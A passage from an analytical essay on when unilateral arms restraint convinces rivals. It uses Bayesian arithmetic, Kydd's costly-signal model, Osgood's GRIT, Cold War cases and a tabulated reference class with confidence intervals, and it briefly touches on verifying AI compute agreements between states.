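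In some cases restraint was both disbelieved and unreturned, as with the Soviet response to Nixon's germ weapons decision. Historians then have to decide whether disbelief caused the lack of response or merely excused it. Looking at what the rival did once the doubt was removed can help, but in Iraq the doubt lasted until after the invasion. In Kazakhstan, seismologists removed much of the doubt in 1986, and the United States continued testing.

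## What makes a rival read restraint as sincere

Reagan's officials dismissed Gorbachev's 1985 test moratorium partly because it came at an easy time for him to pause. A leader who meant to go on arming might have done the same. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief after seeing new evidence, the more likely such a leader was to pause, the less the moratorium should have raised the officials' confidence that Gorbachev was sincere.

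### How far one act can move a belief

Suppose a rival thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a government is sincere. It also thinks that a sincere government would stop testing 60 per cent of the time, and that an insincere one would do so 20 per cent of the time, perhaps to win applause while it prepares its next bomb. Then the government stops. Out of 100 such governments, 20 would be sincere and 12 of those would stop, while 80 would be insincere and 16 of those would stop. So 12 of the 28 governments that stop are sincere, and the rival should raise its estimate from 20 to 43 per cent. In general:

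belief after restraint = p·a / (p·a + (1 − p)·b)

Here p is the rival's initial belief, a is the chance that a sincere government would show restraint, and b is the chance that an insincere one would.

If the rival thinks an insincere government would stop half the time, then 40 of the 80 insincere governments stop, and only 12 of the 52 that stop are sincere. The rival's belief that the government is sincere rises to just 23 per cent. The government has done the same thing in both examples, so it can't work out how persuasive its restraint will be without knowing how often its rival expects an insincere government to stop.

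Repeated acts of restraint can help convince a rival. A second act as informative as the one in the first example would raise the rival's belief in its sincerity from 43 to 69 per cent, and a third would raise it to 87 per cent. But this assumes that each act is fresh evidence, and often it isn't. Washington learned almost nothing new from the second month of Gorbachev's moratorium, though by the eighteenth month a pause kept up only for show would have required a substantial sacrifice.

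### Neither too cheap nor too risky

In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000), the political scientist Andrew Kydd shows that trustworthy actors can reassure each other with such signals if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for the sake of cooperation. The signal has to involve a greater sacrifice than an exploiter would accept to win the rival's trust, but still leave the sender reasonably safe if the rival doesn't reciprocate.

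Offensive realists doubt that any act meets both requirements, because they think a step small enough for a frightened state to risk is also small enough for an exploiter to fake. Kydd replies that a sincere state and an exploiter both suffer if the other side cheats them, but only the exploiter gains by cheating. An exploiter that cooperates therefore always gives up a gain that a sincere state doesn't, so some first step should be small enough for the sincere state to risk but too large for the exploiter to fake.

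Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, turned Kydd's model into a game for money. Two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect in each of two rounds. In the second round, a benign player earns $1 if both cooperate, 67 cents for defecting against a cooperator, 33 cents if both defect, and nothing for cooperating with a defector. A hostile player's payoffs are the same except that the first two are swapped, so it earns $1 for defecting against a cooperator. The first-round payoffs are these amounts multiplied by a number that sets the stakes of that round.

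With these payoffs, a benign player in a single round should cooperate only if it thinks the other player is more likely than not to cooperate. The signal more than doubled the rival's trust, to 43 per cent, but the rival would still refuse to cooperate.

The payoffs also determine how large the first step should be. A hostile player that cooperates in the first round gives up a third of a dollar times the first-round stakes, whatever the other player does. In return, it may get to cheat a benign partner in the second round, which pays two-thirds of a dollar more than mutual defection. If t is the chance that the other player is benign, faking goodwill stops being worthwhile once the first-round stakes exceed 2t. A similar calculation shows that a benign player will risk cooperating while the stakes are below 2t / (1 − 2t), provided t is less than a half.

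| Chance that the other player is benign | Smallest first step that an exploiter won't fake | Largest first step that a benign player will risk |
|---|---|---|
| 33% | 0.67 of the second round | 2.00 |
| 20% | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| 10% | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 5% | 0.10 | 0.11 |

Kydd wrote in a 2005 book that security-seeking states can cooperate "no matter how mistrustful they are to begin with". The arithmetic supports him, since a suitable first step exists in every row, but the range of suitable sizes becomes tiny as trust falls. No government can measure what a missile is worth to its rival to within one per cent, so two deeply suspicious governments could easily choose a step of the wrong size even if both understood the theory perfectly.

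The troop cuts that Gorbachev announced at the United Nations in December 1988 met Kydd's condition about as well as any real act has. He promised to reduce Soviet forces by 500,000 men within two years and to disband six tank divisions stationed in East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary. According to Bunn and Holloway (1998), in *Arms Control without Treaties?*, the withdrawals from Eastern Europe went further than anything NATO had asked for in 14 years of negotiations. A government planning a surprise attack on Western Europe would have badly needed those tanks, but one that only wanted to deter an invasion could manage without them because it still had its nuclear weapons. The chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff said that if the Soviet Union carried out the cuts, the threat of a sudden conventional attack would effectively disappear.

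### Osgood's plan

In his 1962 book *An Alternative to War or Surrender*, the psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a way to build trust from almost nothing. He called it Graduated Reciprocation in Tension-reduction, or GRIT, and thought of it as an arms race in reverse. One side would take a series of small conciliatory steps without waiting for an agreement.

The Clinton St. Quarterly (1987), an American magazine, quoted Osgood's rules. The initiator should announce each step publicly before taking it, present it as part of a deliberate policy, and invite the rival to respond in some form. The steps should be unpredictable to the rival and vary in kind and place, from arms to science and culture. The initiator should continue for a considerable time even if the rival does nothing, but take bigger risks only as the rival responds.

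Several of these rules make sense as applications of Bayes' rule. A long and varied series of gestures is stronger evidence of sincerity than a single gesture because an exploiter would find it harder to keep up, especially after promising each step in public. Leaving the response unspecified also lets the rival choose one that is politically feasible.

Osgood's plan, GRIT, resembles two other strategies. In tit-for-tat, a player cooperates once and then copies whatever the other side does, without explicitly inviting it to reciprocate. In conditional reciprocity, the initiator offers a specific step only if the rival takes a specified one in return. GRIT requires more patience than either, because the initiator keeps making concessions for a while even if the rival doesn't reciprocate.

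The plan also has a weakness, which is that each round raises the stakes and so increases the temptation to cheat. The political scientist Nicholas Wheeler has pointed this out, as did Bidgood, a specialist in nuclear non-proliferation, in an otherwise favourable 2020 article. A rival that behaves well over a scientific exchange may not behave well over missiles. An exploiter might cooperate through all the low-stakes steps in order to cheat on the high-stakes one, as Kydd's model predicts when the first round is too small. *Trust, cooperation, and the tradeoffs of reciprocity* describes a related tension between winning cooperation now and building trust for later. Reliably rewarding cooperation gives exploiters a reason to cooperate too, which makes them harder to identify.

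### The Kennedy experiment

The sociologist Amitai Etzioni thought that something like Osgood's plan had already been tested. His 1967 article *The Kennedy Experiment* examined the months after 10 June 1963, when President Kennedy gave a conciliatory speech at American University in Washington that preceded the Limited Test Ban Treaty. Kennedy asked Americans to reconsider their attitude to the Soviet Union and announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not either.

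The Soviet response was quick and friendly. According to the Wilson Center, Khrushchev said that no president had spoken so openly. Five days after the speech he ordered a halt to the production of strategic bombers, and within ten days the two governments had agreed to set up a hotline.

By the autumn the exchange was slowing down. Etzioni attributed this to its success, because the Soviet Union had begun to offer its own initiatives and Washington had to either match them or spoil the improved mood. The West German government was objecting more and more bitterly, and a presidential election was approaching. The Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives to Reduce Tensions* (2013) argues that Etzioni missed later steps under President Lyndon Johnson, including reciprocal cuts in defence budgets and in the production of nuclear material for weapons. By Bunn and Holloway's count, the two sides also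 withdrew about 20,000 Soviet and 14,000 American troops from the two Germanies. These exchanges stopped after Khrushchev's fall in October 1964 and the escalation of the Vietnam War.

Kennedy was probably not following Osgood. McGeorge Bundy, his national security adviser, said in the 1980s that he had only recently heard of GRIT and that Kennedy had no further initiatives in mind when he gave the speech. The Belfer Center says that Kennedy was familiar with Osgood's book. Bidgood found the book listed in Kennedy's papers, but one entry is for a copy that a man in Ann Arbor had sent in, and presidents receive many books they never read. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, a letter from the peace activist Norman Cousins helped persuade Kennedy to give the speech.

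Kennedy might have used Osgood's method without knowing it, but the halt doesn't fit that method very well. He made it conditional on Soviet behaviour, so Bunn and Holloway class it as conditional reciprocity, although they think the language of the speech was close to what Osgood had in mind. The United States also gave up little by halting, because it had finished a large series of atmospheric tests only the previous November.

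Timing is a bigger problem for Etzioni's reading. In the same speech, Kennedy announced that the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had agreed to hold high-level test ban talks in Moscow. Both leaders were also already looking for ways to improve relations after the Cuban missile crisis. The speech probably sped up that improvement. But a rival that is looking for a deal needs much less persuading than one that suspects a trick, so the case offers little evidence that Osgood's plan can overcome deep distrust.

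### Why a strong signal can still fail

John Foster Dulles, Eisenhower's secretary of state, is the classic example of a leader whom no signal could persuade. In a 1962 article, the political scientist Ole Holsti analysed his public statements about the Soviet Union. When Dulles thought that Soviet behaviour was becoming less hostile, his general opinion of the Soviet Union did not improve, because he attributed the change to Soviet weakness or failure. Someone who reasons this way will not take even friendly behaviour as a sign of good intentions.

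In terms of Bayes' rule, someone like Dulles may start with so little belief in the rival's sincerity that restraint barely changes it. A signal that would raise a 20 per cent belief to 43 per cent raises a 1 per cent belief only to 3 per cent. He may also think an insincere rival is as likely to show restraint as a sincere one (b = a). Then even a dramatic act of restraint doesn't change his belief.

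Khrushchev cut the Soviet armed forces by more than two million men between 1953 and 1961. Bunn and Holloway report that Eisenhower's government dismissed the cuts as propaganda, arguing that economic conditions had forced them on Moscow and that troops mattered little in the nuclear age. Dulles remarked in 1956 that he would rather have the Soviet men standing guard than making atomic bombs.

This was more than prejudice, since Bunn and Holloway themselves think that economic factors played a major role and that Khrushchev wanted the men for farms and factories. Other explanations, such as poverty, weaken a signal even for an open-minded observer. Suppose an insincere government would show restraint 20 per cent of the time if rich and 80 per cent of the time if short of money, and a rival thinks it is equally likely to be either. Then b is 50 per cent, and belief rises only to 23 per cent,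 as in the second example. The sender could be more convincing by showing restraint where it is strong, or by continuing after its finances recover.

But a government that can't afford an arms race may still sincerely want to end it. Khrushchev's bluster about missiles and his support for "wars of national liberation" did more to undermine the credibility of the troop cuts than his shortage of farm workers did, because they gave Washington separate evidence that he wasn't sincere.

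Robert Jervis, in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), argued that people notice evidence that fits what they expect and interpret ambiguous evidence to match. He thought this was sometimes reasonable. Scientists also keep a well-supported theory when one experiment contradicts it, and an intelligence officer who changed his mind after every friendly speech would be useless. But restraint is nearly always ambiguous, so rivals can easily interpret it to fit what they already expect.

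Even Eisenhower and Dulles could be persuaded, though. In an April 1953 speech, Eisenhower said that a Soviet signature on a treaty restoring Austria's independence would be an impressive sign of sincerity. In 1955 the Soviet Union agreed to such a treaty and withdrew its occupation troops. The political scientist Deborah Larson argues that this concession helped make a summit possible that summer. Austria mattered much less militarily than two million soldiers, but the Americans had said beforehand what the concession would mean, which made it awkward to explain away afterwards. Asking a suspicious rival in advance what would change its mind may therefore be more effective than cutting another division.

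Whether restraint seems sincere also depends on who is judging it. In *Knowing the Adversary* (2014), Keren Yarhi-Milo compared how leaders and intelligence agencies judged an opponent's intentions in three periods: Britain watching Nazi Germany in the 1930s, and the Carter and Reagan governments watching the Soviet Union. Leaders relied heavily on vivid information and their own impressions, especially from meetings. Reagan, for example, came to trust Gorbachev partly by spending time with him. Intelligence agencies concentrated on what they were organised to measure, mainly military capabilities. A signal designed for one of these audiences may therefore make little impression on the other.

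### What happens in experiments

*The Price of Peace* (Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun, 2019) used two survey experiments on the American public to test how people read costly signals of reassurance. The people who needed reassurance least were the most likely to change their minds. More suspicious people discounted the same signals, so the signals drove opinions apart.

A calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose one official in a foreign ministry thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that a rival government is sincere, and another thinks there is a 20 per cent chance. If both think a sincere government is three times as likely as an insincere one to show the restraint they have just seen, they move to 82 and 43 per cent, and the gap between them hardly changes. If the suspicious official instead thinks an insincere government would show it nearly as often, as in the second example above,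 he moves only to 23 per cent, and the gap grows from 40 points to 59. A government that signals its sincerity may therefore reassure officials who already lean towards trusting it without persuading the others, which can still be useful if the trusting officials are in charge.

Unlike survey respondents, foreign ministries read intelligence reports and have something at stake, so they have more reason to be careful. The experiments are therefore better evidence about a common habit of mind than about how large its effect would be in Moscow or Beijing.

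In the 1970s and 1980s, the psychologist Svenn Lindskold and his colleagues tested Osgood's plan more directly. They had students play repeated games in which each player could cooperate or exploit the other, usually against an opponent whose moves the experimenters controlled. Students generally cooperated more when the opponent announced conciliatory moves and then carried them out, which supports Osgood's emphasis on doing both. But these tests couldn't show how well students could use the method to tell honest players from cheats, because the experimenters' opponent really was conciliatory and a student who trusted the wrong opponent would lose only a few points in a game.

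Yoder and Haynes did include cheats in their experiment. They recruited 321 people at Purdue University, nearly all undergraduates, and recorded 8,046 observations. Before each game, they told each player their own type and the chance that the other player was benign, which was one-third, one-half or two-thirds. Stakes in the first round ranged from one-fifth to twice those of the second. After the first round, players guessed the other's type and said how confident they were.

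Kydd's mechanism worked in the direction he predicted. When the first round was worth a fifth of the second, benign players made fewer than 60 per cent of the cooperative moves, so cooperation revealed little. When it was worth twice as much, benign players made nearly 85 per cent of the cooperative moves, but few players risked cooperating. Pairs of benign players cooperated in the second round most often when the first-round stakes were between these levels.

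The theory predicts that every benign pair will end up cooperating in 14 of the 18 combinations of trust and stakes, but the results were much worse. Averaged over all levels of trust, the best cooperation rate was just over 40 per cent. With high initial trust it peaked at 54 per cent, and with low trust benign pairs failed to cooperate 60 to 80 per cent of the time even in the middle range of stakes. Kydd had thought that initial mistrust needn't prevent reassurance, but here it made reassurance harder.

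Some players' pessimism lowered their expected earnings. In situations where a benign player could expect to earn more by cooperating in the first round, 43 per cent defected. Defectors also learned less from a friendly move by the other player, guessing that player's type correctly 65 per cent of the time, compared with 79 per cent for cooperators. Yoder and Haynes conclude that worst-case thinking is a trait of some people and not something the situation forces on everyone.

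The players were undergraduates playing for a dollar who couldn't talk to each other, and experienced officials may well reason better. But the experimenters had deliberately designed the game to encourage cooperation, and the players had no allies to placate or history of broken promises to remember. If reassurance often fails under those conditions, a government shouldn't expect one well-chosen act to win over a hostile rival.

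### Proof that gives away too much

Inspection can make announced restraint more believable because it makes faking harder. The rival in the earlier example thought an insincere government would announce restraint half the time. If inspectors would catch four out of five of these false announcements and never accuse an honest government, only 10 per cent of insincere governments would announce restraint and then pass inspection. After a clean inspection, the rival would put the chance that the government is sincere at 60 per cent, compared with 23 per cent after the announcement alone.

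Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman explained in 2020 why governments so seldom accept inspections. The access that lets a rival confirm compliance can also reveal weaknesses it could exploit in a war. If the rival needs more access than the inspected state can safely allow, the two can't reach an agreement, even if both would prefer to stop arming. Coe and Vaynman found this problem in great-power competition between the world wars, in the Cold War, and in Iraq after 1991. By their estimate, the arms races in those three settings account for almost 40 per cent of the world's arming over two centuries.

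Iraq's fear of exposure was reasonable. American newspapers reported in early 1999 that American intelligence had used the United Nations inspections to eavesdrop on the security services protecting Saddam Hussein. Even a government with nothing to hide about its weapons may need to keep its leader's whereabouts secret.

The problem also makes it hard to interpret a refusal of inspections, such as Khrushchev's in the test ban talks. A rival learns little from a refusal if honest governments often refuse too.

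Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, applies Coe and Vaynman's argument to a hypothetical agreement in which the United States and China declare in advance any AI training run above a set amount of computation. Data centres are large and visible, and their operators could produce records of chip use. Cryptographic methods might let the chips confirm how much work they had done without revealing details of the training. Daley thinks such monitoring is promising, but argues that any added assurance may expose something valuable, and that tools that detect violations better also make it easier to infer secrets. If inspectors' access were limited to protect those secrets, domestic opponents could use the remaining doubt to demand more.

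Daley compares this with the 1963 dispute over how many inspections a complete nuclear test ban would need. Each side's figure was a political judgement about how much uncertainty a government should accept, not a seismologist's estimate, and AI negotiators would have to make the same kind of judgement. Daley also says that verification can't create a shared interest in restraint. A developer that expects a small lead to become permanent has little reason to accept monitoring.

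A rival can sometimes verify restraint without sending inspectors. In the late 1960s, while Washington was seeking limits on missile defences, American satellites showed that work had stopped at a Soviet missile defence site near Moscow that was two-thirds complete. Restraint that is visible from outside avoids much of the verification problem, which is one reason why limits on tank divisions are a better signal than limits on laboratory work.

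### Which conditions the evidence supports

*Three-way Street* (1990), by the political scientists Goldstein and Freeman, uses event data to study forty years of relations among the United States, the Soviet Union and China. Researchers compile such data by going through news reports and scoring each action by one country towards another on a scale from hostile to cooperative. Statistical tests can then show whether friendlier behaviour by one government tends to come before friendlier behaviour by another. This largely avoids the selection bias that comes from relying on famous cases, because the data include thousands of minor acts that nobody would put on a list of precedents.

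Bunn and Holloway draw on this work to conclude that GRIT has been much more effective than tit-for-tat. A single friendly act without a request seems to have been too weak to overcome bureaucratic inertia in the rival government. This is fairly good evidence for asking openly and persisting, but weaker evidence about sincerity, because the scores record what governments did, not what they believed. Newspapers also miss secret programmes, so a government that cheated quietly would look cooperative. Goldstein and Freeman's later article *U.S.-Soviet-Chinese Relations* (1991) criticised much of the earlier statistical work for measurement errors and for paying too little attention to China.

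William Rose's *U.S. Unilateral Arms Control Initiatives* (1988) compares six occasions on which the United States held back from testing, producing or deploying a weapon in the hope that the Soviet Union would do the same. Some succeeded and some failed. Rose examined how the two sides bargained, what Moscow stood to gain or lose by reciprocating, and the political setting at home and abroad. Because it includes failures, the study is much better designed than a list of successes, but six cases are too few to separate that many possible causes, and all six involve Soviet reactions to American offers.

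Bunn and Holloway compared nine cases from 1953 to 1992. They classed five as conditional reciprocity, three as GRIT and one as tit-for-tat, and concluded that conditional offers worked best for getting a specific response. This seems to conflict with the finding in favour of Osgood's GRIT plan, but conditional offers and GRIT both include an explicit invitation, which tit-for-tat lacks. Bunn and Holloway also believe that secret talks preceded all the successful conditional measures of the 1960s after the Cuban missile crisis. A leader who has privately sounded out the rival knows roughly what it will accept, and the rival knows that the public announcement is meant for it.

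Bunn and Holloway's sample has the selection bias common in this subject, because it favors successes. Of their nine cases, only Khrushchev's troop cuts failed to get any matching response. They mention the neutron bomb as a failure but leave it out of the nine, and they don't mention Nixon's renunciation of germ weapons at all. Leaders are also more likely to hold private talks when relations are already improving, so the talks may get credit for a success that would have happened anyway.

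The best-supported condition is therefore Kydd's, that the act must be something an exploiter would hate to do and a sincere government can survive. Theory, the Purdue experiment and the 1988 troop cuts all support it. The evidence also gives reasonable support to announcing restraint, asking for a response and continuing for some time, and to choosing acts that the rival can check for itself. The case for private talks beforehand, or for letting the rival name its own test as Eisenhower did over Austria, rests on a few episodes. Some initial trust helps a great deal, but a government can't simply decide to have it.

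A rival that believes a state's restraint is sincere may still not reciprocate if it would rather keep its weapons, and the restraint may provoke opposition at home even when the rival believes it. Western governments believed Gorbachev's troop cuts and answered with concessions of their own, including dropping a nuclear missile planned for Germany. Soviet commanders thought these concessions were far too small, and resented NATO's refusal to discuss its navies, where its lead was greatest. Many people who shared the commanders' view supported the coup against Gorbachev in August 1991.

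## How to build a fairer reference class

Bunn and Holloway's nine cases over-represent successes, and sceptics' lists over-represent failures. Merging the two would not produce a fair sample, because nobody knows how many ordinary cases both sides left out. A researcher who wants to know how often rivals reciprocate restraint has to set the rules for choosing cases before looking at the outcomes.

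### What counts as one case

Each case should be one actor's decision to hold back, recognisable from the next day's newspapers. On 30 July 1985, a reader could have listed Gorbachev's nuclear test moratorium without knowing whether the United States would join it. Nobody can identify an avoided arms race until years later, so a search for avoided arms races finds only successes.

A case should count only if the actor could have gone ahead and a rival could have seen that it did not. This excludes most of Maas's longlist, because committees cancelled those projects quietly. It also excludes Iraq's secret destruction of its weapons in 1991, which in any case followed a Security Council order.

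Each episode should have only one entry, starting with the first decision, so the Soviet and American test halts of 1958 count as one case.

### Where to find cases

The safest sources are records kept for another purpose. Defence budgets show which big weapons a government cancels or postpones, whatever happens afterwards. A researcher could go through the American budgets for 1955 to 1995 and would probably find many decisions that no writer on AI has mentioned. Soviet budgets were secret, so Soviet cases would have to come from public announcements.

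Published lists of arms control cases also help. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022) lists 44 attempts, from ancient Indian laws against poisoned arrows to the 2008 treaty on cluster munitions. The list includes six outright failures and three short-lived limits, which makes it much fairer than the popular ones. But only three of the 44 entries involve no explicit agreement, so someone thinking about stopping first would learn little from the other 41.

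Sceptics have collected some of the missing cases. Trachtenberg, Dodge and Payne (2021), in *The "Action-Reaction" Arms Race Narrative vs. Historical Realities*, argue that other countries have not matched American nuclear restraint. They quote Harold Brown, Carter's defence secretary, on Soviet spending: "when we build, they build; when we cut, they build." They also cite former Pentagon official Franklin Miller's point that Moscow did not follow when the United States reduced its land-based missiles to one warhead each. These are fair examples, but the conclusion is too strong, because Moscow matched the 1991 American pullback of tactical weapons within eight days. Dodge (2026), in *Enduring Arms Control Myths*, extends the sceptical argument over a century, so the book is another useful place to find cases.

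The overlap between two lists gives a rough idea of how many cases both have missed. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way, by marking some, releasing them and counting how many turn up in a second catch. If one list has 20 cases, another has 15, and five appear on both, the estimated total is 20 × 15 / 5, or 60. The true total is probably higher, because famous cases are likely to appear on both lists and obscure ones on neither.

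### Cases that could have gone the other way

To find out how often governments hold back, a researcher also needs cases in which they went ahead. There are too many of these to study, and most are irrelevant. Not going ahead isn't always evidence of restraint either, as with Luxembourg, which has never tested a hydrogen bomb.

Political scientists who study revolutions have the same problem, because almost no country has one in any given year. *The Possibility Principle* (Mahoney and Goertz, 2004) proposes including negative cases only if the outcome was possible. A researcher keeps a case if at least one suspected cause of the outcome was present, and drops it if some other condition made the outcome nearly impossible.

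Under this principle, the American decision in January 1950 to develop the hydrogen bomb is a relevant negative case. President Truman's scientific advisers had recommended against it, so restraint was a real option. Another is the American decision to begin deploying missiles with several independently aimed warheads in June 1970, two months after the Senate voted 72 to 6 for a mutual halt to new strategic weapons. Anyone who cites Nixon's decision on germ weapons as evidence of government restraint should also count these two decisions as evidence that governments often don't hold back.

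The same principle applies to a rival's response, which counts as a failure to return restraint only if the rival had something comparable to give up. None of South Africa's neighbours had a nuclear programme, so the lack of a matching disarmament is not evidence that rivals fail to return restraint.

*Appendix F*, a methods appendix from Cambridge University Press, notes that the possibility principle is less suited to causes that come in degrees and only make an outcome more likely. Trust between governments is one such cause. The researcher therefore has to choose a threshold, and should do so in advance. Otherwise it is tempting to dismiss every awkward failure by claiming that success was never possible.

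### What to record

Scharre and Lamberth have a single column for whether each attempt succeeded. This is reasonable for a summary, but a government can keep its promise while its rival cheats, as happened with germ weapons. Five outcomes need separate entries:

- whether the restraint was still in force, without a break, after ten years
- whether a rival returned it within three years, by actually giving up something comparable
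- whether the rival believed at the time that it was sincere
- whether the rival exploited it
- whether the actor ended up worse off than if it had gone ahead

The time limits are somewhat arbitrary, but they prevent a researcher from waiting until a case turns out well. The United States halted its tests in 1992, seven years after Gorbachev's moratorium, and that is too late to count as a response to it. The final entry is the hardest to fill in because it requires a guess about events that never happened.

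The researcher should also record the conditions that might explain these outcomes: how much the actor gave up, how well a rival could verify this, how quickly the actor could reverse the decision, and whether relations were getting better or worse. Ideally, one person would record the conditions using only material from before the rival responded, and someone else would record the outcomes. A person who already knows that the rival refused is likely to judge relations as worse than they were.

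Even then, some conditions are difficult to separate. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), more than a dozen nuclear agreements have had verification requirements, compared with only two major agreements on other weapons since the Second World War. If a study found that verified agreements last longer, the cause might therefore be something about nuclear agreements rather than verification.

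### Why belief has to come from the rival's records

The government that shows restraint is a poor source on whether its rival believed it. It knows only what the rival chose to tell it, and its leaders usually want the gesture remembered as a success. They may also leave it out of their accounts. Bidgood and Revill (2026) note in *Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust* that Nixon's memoirs don't mention the renunciation of germ weapons.

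The rival's internal papers are much better evidence. Gorbachev told Reagan about his test moratorium in a private letter on 28 July 1985 and announced it publicly the next day. On 13 August a White House memorandum described it as a "grandstand call", and Reagan's diary treats it largely as propaganda. The memorandum and the diary weren't written to impress Moscow, so they are good evidence that Reagan did not believe the moratorium was sincere.

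Public statements can mislead in either direction. Gorbachev praised Bush's nuclear pullback on television in October 1991, which suggests that Moscow believed the offer was genuine. But his foreign policy adviser, Anatoly Chernyaev, wrote in his diary at the time that many senior officials doubted it and needed persuading, so the fair entry for Moscow's belief is "split".

Later interviews fall in between. Sergei Rogov, a Russian specialist on the United States, told Western scholars that the Soviet military would not have believed American assurances about germ weapons no matter what Washington did to prove them. He may well be right, but he was recalling other people's opinions long afterwards.

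A record of whether the rival believed in the restraint also needs a date, because belief can change. Alan Collins, a scholar of the period, argues that Gorbachev's persistence with the moratorium began to wear down Western distrust. A researcher could therefore write "no" for August 1985 and something more favourable for early 1987. If the rival's archives are closed, the researcher can honestly write only "unknown".

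### A worked example

The tables below are an original illustration of the method, based on well-known cases rather than a systematic search, so the percentages are not forecasts.

The first 12 cases form a narrow class, in which Washington or Moscow held back and the other could see it. The last four appear only in a wider class, because they involve a joint treaty, a secret decision, or an actor with a doubtful ability to go ahead. Eight of the cases need a short introduction:

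- **Minuteman cap, 1964.** Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary, decided to stop at 1,000 Minuteman long-range missiles. The Soviet Union kept building and had overtaken the American total of long-range land-based missiles by about 1970.
- **B-1 cancellation, 1977.** Carter cancelled production of a new bomber, largely because cruise missiles looked like a cheaper alternative. Soviet bomber development continued, and Reagan revived the B-1 in October 1981.
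- **Russian missile moratorium, 2019.** When the United States announced that it was leaving the INF Treaty, Russia promised not to deploy missiles of the banned ranges until American ones appeared. Washington said that Russia had already deployed some. Moscow ended the moratorium in August 2025.
- **Anti-satellite pledge, 2022.** The United States promised not to carry out destructive tests of missiles against satellites. Russia and China responded negatively.
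- **Washington Naval Treaty, 1922.** The United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy limited their battleships. Japan left at the end of 1936.
- **South Africa, 1990.** The government began dismantling its six nuclear bombs in secret and told the world in 1993.
- **Ukraine, 1994.** Ukraine agreed to send Russia the Soviet long-range warheads left on its territory, though Moscow had kept control of the launch codes. Russia promised to respect Ukraine's borders, seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of the country in 2022.
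- **Libya, 2003.** Muammar Gaddafi gave up his nuclear and chemical weapons programmes, and American and British experts removed nuclear equipment. In 2011 NATO air strikes helped rebels overthrow him.

| Decision | Held ten years | Returned | Believed | Exploited | Worse off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet troop cuts, 1955 | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Soviet test halt, 1958 | No | Yes | No | No | No |
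| US atmospheric test halt, 1963 | Yes | Yes | Unknown | No | No |
| US Minuteman cap, 1964 | Yes | No | Unknown | Yes | Disputed |
| US germ weapons, 1969 | Yes | No | Split | Yes | No |
| US B-1 bomber, 1977 | No | No | Unknown | No | No |
| US neutron bomb, 1978 | No | No | Unknown | No | Yes, with allies |
| Soviet test halt, 1985 | No | No | No | No | Disputed |
| Soviet troop cuts, 1988 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Disputed |
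| US tactical nuclear pullback, 1991 | Yes | Yes | Split | Disputed | No |
| Russian missile moratorium, 2019 | Too recent | No | Unknown | No | Unknown |
| US anti-satellite pledge, 2022 | Too recent | No | Unknown | No | No |
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Yes | Yes | Split | Disputed | Disputed |
| South Africa, 1990 | Yes | Nothing to match | Not announced | No | No |
| Ukraine, 1994 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Disputed |
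| Libya, 2003 | Yes | No | Yes | Disputed | Disputed |

The table below lists the conditions for the same cases. "From outside" means that a rival could check using seismographs, satellites or public records. The last column compares relations with those a year earlier.

| Decision | Value given up | How a rival could check | Reversal | Relations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet troop cuts, 1955 | Medium | Poorly | Quick | Better |
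| Soviet test halt, 1958 | Low | From outside | Quick | Better |
| US atmospheric test halt, 1963 | Low | From outside | Quick | Better |
| US Minuteman cap, 1964 | Low | From outside | Slow | Better |
| US germ weapons, 1969 | Low | Poorly | Slow | Better |
| US B-1 bomber, 1977 | Medium | From outside | Slow | Worse |
| US neutron bomb, 1978 | Medium | Poorly | Quick | Worse |
| Soviet test halt, 1985 | Medium | From outside | Quick | Better |
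| Soviet troop cuts, 1988 | High | From outside | Slow | Better |
| US tactical nuclear pullback, 1991 | Low | Poorly | Slow | Better |
| Russian missile moratorium, 2019 | Medium | Poorly | Quick | Worse |
| US anti-satellite pledge, 2022 | Low | From outside | Quick | Worse |
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | High | From outside | Slow | Better |
| South Africa, 1990 | High | Inspectors, later | Slow | Better |
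| Ukraine, 1994 | Disputed | Inspectors | Slow | Better |
| Libya, 2003 | Medium | Inspectors | Slow | Better |

### How often restraint lasted, and how often a rival returned it

With so few cases, chance alone could move the percentages a long way. A standard formula, the Wilson interval, gives a range of plausible values. For k successes in n cases, the 95 per cent range is:

(k + 1.92 ± 1.96 × √(k(n − k)/n + 0.96)) / (n + 3.84)

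For four successes in 12 cases, this gives (5.92 ± 3.73) / 15.84, or 14 to 61 per cent.

| Outcome | Narrow class | Range | Wide class | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held ten years | 6 of 10 (60%) | 31–83% | 10 of 14 (71%) | 45–88% |
| Returned | 4 of 12 (33%) | 14–61% | 5 of 15 (33%) | 15–58% |
| Returned, with two disputed cases recoded | 6 of 12 (50%) | 25–75% | 7 of 15 (47%) | 25–70% |

The ten-year figures leave out the decisions of 2019 and 2022, even though Russia's moratorium has already ended. The anti-satellite pledge can't count as a success until 2032, and counting recent failures before recent successes would make restraint look less durable than it is.

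The two disputed cases are the neutron bomb and germ weapons. Scharre and Lamberth count the neutron bomb as a success, because neither superpower deployed it, and the ban on biological weapons as generally successful, with some exceptions. Here both count as unreturned, because Moscow promised to forgo a neutron bomb it hardly needed and secretly expanded its germ weapons programme. Scharre and Lamberth's verdicts fit their question of whether states restrained their behaviour, but applying them here would raise the narrow share from 33 to 50 per cent. A stricter researcher could instead lower the share to 25 per cent by arguing that the United States stopped testing in October 1958 because of the Geneva talks, after the Soviet Union had already resumed.

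Widening the class makes restraint look more durable but no more likely to be reciprocated. The extra durability is suspect, because South Africa, Ukraine and Libya are famous for disarming completely and so are on the list partly because of how they turned out. North Korea agreed in 1994 to freeze its plutonium programme but restarted it within ten years. Adding North Korea would reduce the share of cases in the wider class where restraint lasted from 71 to 67 per cent.

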